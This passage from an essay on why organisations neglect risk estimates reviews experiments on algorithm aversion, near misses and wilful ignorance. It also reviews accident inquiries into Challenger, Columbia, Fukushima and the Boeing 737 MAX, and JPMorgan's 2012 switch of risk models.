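Other experimenters found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They measured the weight people gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163 and revises to 156.5 has moved halfway towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0.

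In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants gave it a weight of 0.45 if the researchers said it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they said it came from other people. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations (*d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People also gave more weight to advice from algorithms when 215 of them forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when 286 predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Academic researchers who were asked to guess the results of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer human advice.

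The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues did not let people see the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes also tended to favour it or were roughly indifferent. People's choices also depended on whose judgement the alternative was. When Logg and colleagues used the airline task from 2015, again without showing past results, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

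Senior managers deciding on a release have usually seen the company's models make mistakes, and are comparing the models with their own judgement. Both conditions make people less willing to rely on a model. Experience in the job may add to this reluctance. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 online participants and 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for a living. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whatever its source, and with algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than the amateurs. The experiment is only weak evidence about executives, because the two groups differed in age, sex and much else besides expertise, and the accuracy comparison rests on three events. Company records of managers who overrode models are better evidence, because real jobs and money were at stake.

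Recent reviews suggest that neither attitude is general. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it more capable and saw no need to treat the case individually. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, a co-author of the review, gives fraud detection as an example of a task people like to leave to AI. People resist AI in medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise what is unusual about them.

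A release decision could fall on either side, because calculating how often a valve sticks looks like a task for a model, but managers who have spent three years on a product may see it as a special case that general statistics miss, much as patients see themselves. The same review found stronger appreciation in what people said than in what they did, so a survey showing that a company's managers trust its risk model is weak evidence that they will follow it.

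Another meta-analysis, with data at *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, found a modest average resistance to AI (−0.21). The true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, so the average is a poor guide to any particular company. It also found smaller effects in more realistic experiments. Dislike of algorithms may therefore explain less of the neglect in real organisations than the laboratory results suggest, and incentives may explain more.

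### Near misses

False alarms make a risk model look bad, and people who ignore its warnings look good if they escape harm by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a project manager who made the same decisions in every version of a story, but whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People judged the manager much more kindly when luck saved the mission than when it failed.

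Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. This is a step in the normalisation of deviance, and it occurred here without the influence of an organisation or years of habit.

Treating a near miss as a success can be a serious error. Suppose a part breaks on either 10% or 1% of missions, engineers think the two rates equally likely, and a break destroys the spacecraft half the time. On the next mission the part breaks and the spacecraft survives. The chance of that was 5% under the high rate and 0.5% under the low one, so the engineers should now be 91% sure that the high rate is correct. If they record only that the spacecraft came back, the same calculation gives 49%, almost unchanged from the 50% they started with.

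Managers could also take a near miss as a warning, particularly if someone shows them how close the disaster was. What they learn about it probably depends on the company's reporting form. A form that records only "mission completed" makes the 49% answer more likely, while one that also records which parts failed and what prevented an accident at least gives people the facts they need for the 91% answer.

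It is less clear how far Dillon and Tinsley's result applies to an actual release meeting. Volunteers reading about a manager have no reputation at stake and hear no objection from the engineer who saw the broken part. In a real meeting, that engineer might correct the mistake, but a boss who took the original risk and would rather call it good judgement might make it worse.

### Choosing not to know

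In the experiments described so far, decision-makers had the information and misjudged it. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let people avoid the information. Participants chose between two options, each of which set a payment for themselves and one for an anonymous second person. In one version, they could see both people's payments. In another, they saw only their own but could find out the other person's at no cost.

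Many people did not look and took the payment that was better for themselves. Selfish choices were more common than in the version where everyone could see the consequences. If only people who were selfish anyway had declined to look, the two versions would have produced about the same number of generous choices. Evidently, some people who would be generous if they knew the facts prefer not to know them.

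*Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and co-authors, combined later experiments of this kind and found the same pattern. People often avoid learning how their choices affect others, and they are less generous when they have that option. Their motives are harder to establish. Some may be protecting a good opinion of themselves, while others may be inattentive or not care enough to click.

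The same temptation can arise with a safety test. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a free test would show whether it is, and a manager earns a $10,000 bonus for launching. The manager would never launch a product known to be dangerous. Skipping the test secures the $10,000, but running it reduces the expected bonus to $8,000. The manager skips the test because a bad result would stop the launch. A company that bears so little of the harm that it would launch whatever the result has no such reason to avoid the test.

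Deliberate ignorance of this kind leaves an investigator little to find beyond a test that nobody got round to running. There is no hidden bad result or overruled engineer. Fixing the list of tests before anyone can guess the results removes much of the opportunity for it, as does giving the decision to run them to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

In a company, though, one person usually cannot keep the facts from everyone. An engineer may run the test unasked, and the manager then has to ignore a result instead of avoiding one. But hierarchy can also make ignorance easier. In the experiment, choosers had to decline the information themselves, whereas an executive can let staff know that bad news should come with a solution, and then never hear most of it. The experiments do not measure how often either happens.

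### The cost of a written estimate

The manager in that example avoided knowledge to keep a bonus, but a company may also avoid it because it fears being punished in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about corporate risk decisions, and they punished companies that had analysed a risk and then gone ahead. A document that weighs the price of a safer part against the expected number of deaths can look callous to a jury, even though regulators make similar comparisons when deciding which safety measures to require.

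The prospect of punitive damages, which are awards beyond the victim's losses, can make careful analysis a bad investment. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $100 million in compensation, an expected loss of $1 million. An analysis costing $100,000 would reveal a cheap improvement that cuts the chance to 0.6%. The company's expected loss would then be $700,000, including the cost of the analysis, so the analysis is worth doing. Now suppose that after an accident a jury would add $60 million because the company had estimated the remaining risk in writing. That adds $360,000 to the expected loss, bringing it to $1.06 million. The company now expects to lose less by skipping the analysis, which leaves the chance of an accident at 1%.

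In this example, the analysis loses the company money once the expected punitive award exceeds $50 million. A company might respond by doing the analysis without writing it down. It can then use the result, but nobody can later check how good the estimate was, and a new manager may not know that it exists.

The jurors' reaction is partly justified. Takata knew that its airbag inflators had ruptured in tests and sold them anyway, and if courts ignored such knowledge, companies would have little reason to act on their own warnings. But the same kind of document can come from a company that looked for the danger, fixed most of it and honestly recorded what was left. Jurors who punish both companies alike discourage honest records. If they punished a failure to investigate at least as severely, companies would no longer gain by staying silent. In the example, a $60 million award against the company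 that never analysed the risk would raise its expected loss to $1.6 million.

Mock jurors' awards are hypothetical and may differ from what a company pays after a real trial, in which lawyers argue over the document and a judge may reduce the sum. Viscusi's experiment also studied jurors, and did not measure whether executives respond to such verdicts by writing less down. Executives would do so only if they expected these verdicts and cared more about them than about the accidents that the analysis could prevent.

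## Accident inquiries: Challenger, Columbia, Fukushima and the 737 MAX

After a serious accident, investigators can read an organisation's files and question its managers under oath. They learn more about a single decision than an experimenter can from hundreds of volunteers, and the people they question had careers, budgets and other people's lives at stake. Inquiries or courts have examined the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In each case, somebody had estimated a relevant danger beforehand. The organisations handled these estimates very differently, and people still disagree about whether some of those who set them aside acted unreasonably.

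### Challenger: a warning without a number

NASA launched Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. Sometimes gas got past the first ring, leaving only the second to hold it in. The engineers called this blow-by.

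On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at lift-off would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had shown the worst blow-by in a joint of this type. Cold rubber is stiffer, so the engineers feared that the rings would close the gap too slowly at ignition. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how they explained this to NASA's managers by telephone that evening, using faxed charts. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F.

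Most of the managers on the line were from the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, and they disliked the recommendation. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later conceded that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but he doubted that anyone in Utah, where the engineers were, had heard him.

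Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, the most senior executive in the room, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

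Lund told the commission that he had changed his mind because the burden of proof had changed. At earlier reviews, Marshall had made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues found themselves looking for proof that the boosters would fail, and they had none. No such proof was possible, because even the best model could only have given a probability. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints on Challenger had held, so a proof that the cold would make the joints fail would have been wrong about those five.

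The burden of proof matters a great deal in a launch decision. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) puts the value of the shuttle at $3 billion. If waiting for a warmer day had cost NASA $30 million, an extra 1% chance of losing the vehicle would have cancelled the gain from launching on time, even without counting the loss of the crew. A manager who demands proof of failure before agreeing to a delay is in effect setting the threshold for that risk close to 100%.

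Not everyone on the call remembered a reversal. *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger*, which Boisjoly wrote with Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), quotes another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, who thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Lund and Mason recalled the managers' final discussion as calm and rational. All of them were testifying after seven people had died, and Lund's version shifts some of the blame from Thiokol to Marshall. But Lund also spoke against his own interest when he admitted that he should have noticed what was happening.

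### Whether the engineers' case was weak

Marshall's managers had a better defence in the data than in the schedule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together". Somebody on the call had pointed out that a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also shown blow-by, which was evidence against cold as the cause. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but when the managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

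Edward Tufte, who writes about the design of charts, later made this criticism much more harshly. According to Robison and colleagues, he blamed the engineers for sending 13 charts, none of which plotted O-ring damage against temperature. The charts left out 92% of the temperature data, including all the flights on which nothing had gone wrong, and without those flights nobody can tell whether damage is more common in the cold. Tufte drew the missing graph and claimed that no one who saw it would have dared to launch.

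Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers had asked for the temperatures on earlier flights but did not have them. They also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong things. His graph scores total damage to the rings, whereas the engineers feared that a ring would not seal at all, and it mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures. The flight at 53°F worried the engineers because the grease between the rings had turned black over an arc of as much as 110 degrees around the joint. On the flight at 75°F, the grease was light grey over an arc of 30 to 40 degrees. Boisjoly, a co-author, is defending his own conduct, but readers can check the point about temperatures without trusting him.

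Their account also shows that the evidence was mixed. In 1985 Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then moved the plates apart roughly as fast as a real joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) for more than ten minutes. But Thiokol had also fired four full-size motors on the ground with rings at 47 to 50°F, and every seal had held. Mulloy could cite two further tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F (−1°C), though not in a real joint.

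The engineers had only weak evidence that the seals would fail. The evidence for safety at 26°F was no stronger, because no shuttle had launched anywhere near that temperature. Statisticians later fitted a model to the 23 earlier launches with data and estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13%. By then they knew to examine temperature, but even a tenth of that estimate would have been enough to postpone a launch if Thiokol had needed to show that the boosters were safe.

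### How the warning stopped at Marshall

The decision to launch belonged to officials above Marshall's managers, including Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at headquarters. A Marshall deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich that afternoon. Stanley Reinartz, who headed Marshall's shuttle office, told the Rogers Commission that he had made the decision not to.

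Mulloy spoke to Aldrich at about 11.30 that night and told him that bad weather at sea had driven back the ships that recover the boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes and other parts. The rules required this call because the weather fell outside a written launch criterion. Mulloy did not mention that he had just spent more than two hours arguing with Thiokol about the seals, because no criterion covered the temperature of the joints and he regarded Thiokol's concern as a matter for his own level of management that Thiokol had resolved.

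The procedure meant to prevent launches with unresolved seal problems had also stopped working. In 1982 NASA had classed the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After finding serious O-ring erosion in 1985, it imposed a launch constraint, which barred shuttle flights until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Mulloy, who had the authority to waive it, did so for six flights in a row before Challenger. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint or the waivers.

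Challenger involved two kinds of neglect. Thiokol's managers dismissed their engineers' recommendation without new evidence about cold seals, and Marshall's managers then kept the dispute from the people who had authority to stop the launch. Diane Vaughan's account of drift fits the years of waivers well, but it fits the evening before the launch less well, because by then the engineers clearly no longer regarded the risk as normal.

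### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA also had numerical estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, though nobody used them the night before Challenger's launch. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that the estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

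Estimates for the main engines, a separate system from the boosters, divided less clearly between engineers and managers. Marshall's engineers put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300, while their management put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were much nearer to NASA's managers than to the consultant, which suggests that having a stake in the product can affect an estimate as much as rank does.

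IEEE Spectrum traced where the low figures came from. NASA planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe, on a shuttle, and the law required an estimate of the chance that an accident would scatter the fuel. The first contractor noted that between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. The committee overseeing the study decided that modern boosters must be better and told the contractor to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, working for the Air Force, reexamined the data and estimated about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis in 1985 and put the chance of a fracture in a booster's case or joints at 1 in 100,000.

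The committee had some reason to discount the failures of old motors, because design errors do get fixed. Feynman reduced the historical failure rate of 1 in 25 to 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and thought that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. The committee reduced the rate by a factor of at least 17, and the second contractor found no quantitative justification for the reduction. After the accident, NASA's chief engineer defended 1 in 100,000 in Congress and called it the design objective. NASA had replaced an estimate with a target, which is the form of neglect in which an organisation alters its model until it gives the result the organisation wants.

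The shuttle's record before Challenger was too short to show whether the risk of losing a vehicle was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 per flight. Even at 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two vehicles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is 39% if the risk is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

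NASA had a reason to distrust such numbers. During the Apollo programme, it hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing someone on the moon and bringing them back, and the answer was below 5%. A former deputy chief engineer told IEEE Spectrum that the head of NASA feared publishing the figure would do irreparable harm and disbanded the effort. NASA then attempted seven landings and succeeded in six. If each attempt had a 5% chance, the probability of at least six successes in seven would be about one in ten million, so General Electric's figure was badly wrong, at least for the spacecraft that eventually flew.

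Going against that study turned out well, but it was still neglect because, by this account, the administrator objected to the publicity and not to the arithmetic. It also led NASA to rely on engineering judgement from then on and not to collect the failure data that a better calculation would have needed, so its managers could later say truthfully that the data were too poor for statistics.

They were less suspicious of calculations that reassured them. To predict how deeply hot gas would erode an O-ring, engineers had fitted a curve to a handful of measurements, some of which were twice the fitted value and some half. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal with a cut three times as deep as the erosion on an earlier flight, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed, and the rings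 were not designed to erode at all.

Feynman found that NASA had loosened the rules for the main engines' turbine blades in the same way. The original rule, which followed aviation practice, certified an engine for half the time that two samples had run without failing, and aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA later set a limit of 1,375 seconds for some blades, the running time at which inspectors had found a crack. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, so no blade had ever failed. Feynman granted that this might be correct if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew whether they did.

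### Columbia: a model outside its range

After Challenger, NASA began to fund the kind of analysis it had avoided. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford and her colleague Paul Fischbeck studied the thousands of tiles that protected a shuttle from the heat of re-entry, and reported to NASA in 1990. They divided the shuttle's surface into zones and, for each zone, estimated the probabilities of four events in a chain: a tile comes loose because of debris or a poor bond, neighbouring tiles follow, the heat burns through the skin, and something vital underneath fails.

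*Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994) found that 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the risk, so an average tile in that group was about 32 times as dangerous as an average tile outside it. Some of the most dangerous tiles were not in the hottest areas, and a maintenance crew that went by temperature alone would have missed them. The study recommended checking the bonds of the most dangerous tiles and strengthening the insulation on the external fuel tank and the boosters, since pieces of insulation could break off at launch and hit the tiles. It calculated that such improvements could cut the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure by about 70%.

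Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, who carried out the 1990 study, wrote in 1994 that NASA was using their risk scale to decide which tiles to maintain first. After the Columbia accident, Paté-Cornell gave a more mixed account in Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003). She said the Kennedy Space Center had tested the critical zones, and she had heard that the Marshall Space Flight Center had reinforced the foam on the fuel tank. But she had also heard that managers at the Johnson Space Center saw no reason in the report to change their tile maintenance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) lists the study among more than 50 earlier reports that it reviewed.

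On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank shortly after lift-off and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and its crew of seven died. The study NASA had paid for anticipated only part of this accident. It warned that insulation from the tank could damage the heat shield, but the board found, in a list of findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that the foam had fatally damaged the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon panels rather than tiles. Keeping the foam on the tank would have saved Columbia, but following every recommendation about tile bonds would not have.

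The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) notes that the original design requirements did not allow the shuttle's tank to shed any foam. It shed foam anyway, and the shuttles kept coming back. Sally Ride, the former astronaut who served on both the Challenger and the Columbia inquiries, told FlightGlobal that people got used to the damage and came to treat it as a repair job between flights. In March 2000, a review team set up by NASA's head warned the agency against accepting a risk only because earlier flights had succeeded.

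While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from the foam. It predicted that the foam could have cut all the way through the tiles. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that any damage would not threaten the shuttle's safety, and mission managers accepted this conclusion.

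The engineers had evidence about Crater's past errors, but it was weak grounds for overriding the model. It came from test pieces hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit Columbia, so it gave them almost no basis for expecting Crater to err on the safe side this time. Ride also explained, at a briefing transcribed by SpaceRef, that Crater was not designed for impacts on the carbon panels and that there had been very little discussion of those panels. The alarming output was therefore about the wrong part of the wing, although engineers who believed it would have been right to worry.

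The engineers were less confident than their conclusion suggests, because they also asked for photographs of the wing from orbit, a request managers refused. Opinions had formed early. The foam analysis took a whole weekend, and before it was finished, e-mails were circulating that suggested the carbon panels could withstand a hit. According to the chronology at Spaceflight Now, these e-mails may have encouraged a belief that foam was no danger to the panels.

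Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, was cautious at first about blaming anyone. He called Crater rudimentary, little more than a spreadsheet, and told FlightGlobal, "Obviously it was wrong, but that is hindsight." The board's final report was harsher. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at any hint of a problem, but the board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks with no supporting analysis, qualitative or quantitative.

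### Fukushima: sending the estimate for further study

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood about 10 metres above the sea, and its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed it to withstand a tsunami of less than 6 metres. In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake scientists said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. TEPCO's engineers asked a subsidiary to calculate how high a tsunami from such an earthquake could be at the plant, and in the spring of 2008 it came up with a figure of up to 15.7 metres.

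The engineers took the estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. In July 2008 he decided not to act on it yet and to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the method behind it, and the plant kept running. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator about the estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and knocked out nearly all its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

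Asking experts to check a surprising number is often right, and Muto had grounds for it. The government panel had expressed low confidence in parts of its forecast, and specialists disagreed about whether such an earthquake could occur off Fukushima. But the plant would keep running with the risk while the experts studied it. The panel put the chance of such an earthquake on any one stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years. Taken at face value, that is about 0.6% for each three years of waiting. TEPCO could have accepted that risk openly, or waterproofed its emergency generators in the meantime as a cheap precaution. It set no deadline for acting if the experts had not finished, and by 2011 it had neither built a wall nor sealed the buildings.

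Japanese courts have reached different answers about the estimate.

| Ruling | Outcome | View of the tsunami estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, criminal case, 2019 | Muto and two other former executives acquitted | Not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant |
| Supreme Court, evacuees' claims against the state, June 2022 | State not liable | Left open, because a wall built to the estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami |
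| Tokyo District Court, shareholders' case, July 2022 | Four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen | Reliable enough to require action |
| Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal, 2023 | Acquittals upheld | Not reliable enough |
| Supreme Court, criminal case, March 2025 | Acquittals of Muto and one colleague made final; the third man had died | No error in the lower courts' view |
| Tokyo High Court, shareholders' appeal, June 2025 | Award overturned | Not enough to make the executives foresee the danger |

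The courts disagreed partly because they faced different questions. Prosecutors must meet a much higher standard of proof than shareholders seeking damages. The courts also considered different remedies. TEPCO's staff thought a sea wall would take about four years, which would have been too late, so the criminal case depended largely on whether the executives should have shut the plant down, a step that only a very reliable estimate could justify. The district court in the shareholders' case considered watertight doors and rooms, which a much less reliable estimate could justify. An estimate's reliability does not alone determine the right response, and much of the argument about the 15.7-metre estimate is about what TEPCO would have had to give up if it had accepted it.

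In its ruling on the state's liability, the Supreme Court noted that the actual earthquake was far larger than the one in the calculation, and that water came over the site from directions the calculation had not predicted. The calculated tsunami height of 15.7 metres was close to the real height, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was. One of the four justices dissented, arguing that proper measures, including watertight buildings, would probably have prevented the disaster.

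### The 737 MAX: acting on the model, but slowly

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilots' command. Barkett and colleagues recount how Boeing widened the program's authority during development and let it depend on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died.

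Boeing's earlier safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and react within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had not given this finding to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so fewer outsiders were in a position to discover it.

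In early December 2018, after the crash, the FAA's own analysts calculated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, which they assumed to be about 4,800 aircraft flying for decades. The FAA had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

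The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes, which shocked people when a congressional committee published it in December 2019, covered the whole life of a 737 MAX fleet that mostly did not exist yet. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate works out at one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were in service during the 14 weeks between the analysis and the second crash, so the FAA's model implied a risk of about 1% over that period. An official who accepted that risk to avoid grounding the fleet had used the model, even if 1% was too high.

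A better criticism is that the model assumed 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly. The one crash that had already happened was evidence against this assumption, because the MAX had been in service for only 17 months. The fleet had accumulated roughly 150 aircraft-years by then, and at the model's rate the probability of a crash in that time was below 2%. The early crash could have been bad luck, but the analysts could have calculated what share of crews would have to fail for one crash by then to be unsurprising. It would have been far above 1 in 100.

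The crews' share of the blame is still disputed. The Lion Air pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew had the FAA's instructions and followed some of them before losing control, but American investigators have argued that the final Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew flew. Even if the Americans are right, the FAA's estimate is hard to defend, because it was an estimate of how real crews would behave.

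### Hindsight and missing cases

Everyone who investigated these decisions knew how they had ended. NASA's own history of the Marshall center, *Power to Explore*, sums up the Rogers Commission's view of Challenger as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. Before 1985, the accident did not look predictable to the engineers. Robison and colleagues point out that the engineers saw the flights one at a time. Problems appeared in different joints and at different places on the joint, and often had a plausible cause, such as holes in the putty or the pressure used to test for leaks. The engineers began to suspect temperature only after the fifteenth flight. Plotting damage against temperature is easy for someone who already knows which of a dozen variables to choose.

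Hindsight also affects the witnesses. The commission relied partly on what officials said they would have done when it concluded that the top officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. He may well be right, but almost anyone in his position would have testified the same way.

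Documents from before the accident are much safer evidence. Thiokol's fax, TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate and the FAA's analysis are all dated, so hindsight could not have shaped their contents. But hindsight can still affect which documents an investigator picks out. A shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and engineers worried about many of them. If a turbine blade had broken in 1986, Feynman's account of the 1,375-second limit would now be the famous warning instead of the one about O-rings.

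Selection is a more serious problem, because inquiries follow accidents, not safe flights. In a hypothetical industry with 10,000 risky launches, managers override a written objection to 1,000, and ten of those end in accidents. The other 9,000 draw no objection, and five end in accidents. Investigators will find an overridden objection before ten of the 15 accidents, while managers who override one will see no accident 99% of the time. Both figures are accurate, and an overridden launch is still 18 times as likely to end in an accident as one that drew no objection.

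The same ten out of 15 could come from an industry where engineers' objections do not predict accidents. If engineers there objected at random to two launches in three, and managers always overrode them, two accidents in three would follow an overridden objection by chance. Telling the two industries apart requires knowing how often engineers object to launches that go well, and accident inquiries do not collect that information.

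The four cases contain a little evidence about warnings that were ignored without disaster. Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights that returned safely. Foam had fallen on many flights before Columbia's last one without killing anyone. NASA's rejection of General Electric's risk estimate for the moon landing is known only because a journalist asked about it twenty years later. Heeded warnings are just as hard to find. Few people outside Japan have heard of the one at the Tokai nuclear plant, down the coast from Fukushima, where the owner raised the wall around the seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami estimate. The 2011 wave would have overtopped the old wall but not the new one. Workers had not finished sealing the new wall, so the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept running.

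## Company records: banks, forecasters and hiring managers

Accident inquiries seldom reveal how often managers ignored similar warnings without an accident. Company records can partly fill this gap. A bank records each borrower's estimated chance of default, decides whether to lend, and later learns who failed to repay. Manufacturers that forecast sales and employers that test job applicants keep similar records. Because these decisions recur thousands of times, researchers can count how often managers set a model aside and check whether doing so led to better or worse results. The harm is mostly lost money or a bad hire, so the managers' task is very different from launching a spacecraft, but they also had far more chances to learn from their mistakes.

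Dated files also show when a company changed its model, and whether the old one had just given an unwelcome result.

### JPMorgan's new loss model

The Chief Investment Office of the US bank JPMorgan Chase managed about $350 billion of excess deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that gain or lose value as companies look more or less likely to default. One limit on this portfolio used value-at-risk, the kind of estimate that Goldman Sachs had stopped trusting during the financial crisis. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit for four days in a row, and senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, received reports of the breach.

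The office's analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office switched to a new model on 30 January. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that the new model immediately halved the portfolio's reported risk, which ended the breach.

The analysts could have been right about the old model, but how strict a limit is depends on the model used to measure the risk. Suppose the limit is 100, and a portfolio measures 110 under the old model and 55 under the new one. Traders could now enlarge the portfolio by about 80% before reaching the limit again. To keep the limit equally strict, the bank would have had to halve it, but the bank did not lower it. During the first quarter, the traders tripled the portfolio's face value from $51 billion to $157 billion.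 The bank later discovered that the new model relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and in May it went back to the old one. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

In February another of the bank's models, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, had produced a much more specific warning, that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, wrote that the figures looked "like garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. Patrick Hagan, its head of quantitative analysis, thought it madness to extrapolate as far as the model did, to losses with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. This was a fairer objection, since nobody has enough data on credit derivatives to check such an estimate.

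Hagan objected to the size of the estimate, but the more alarming news was that it had doubled since January, when the same model gave $3.1 billion. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model group, explained that nobody had changed the model and that $33 billion of new positions accounted for the whole increase. Even a model that exaggerated every loss threefold would still have measured the doubling correctly. The traders' manager disputed the $33 billion. By the time Venkatakrishnan had persuaded the head of the office, the traders had made their disastrously large purchases of late March.

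The $6.3 billion estimate was close to the actual loss, but that doesn't show the model was accurate. The estimate was for a loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance, which should almost never occur. If anything, the model probably understated the portfolio's risk, although the traders also enlarged the portfolio after the February estimate.

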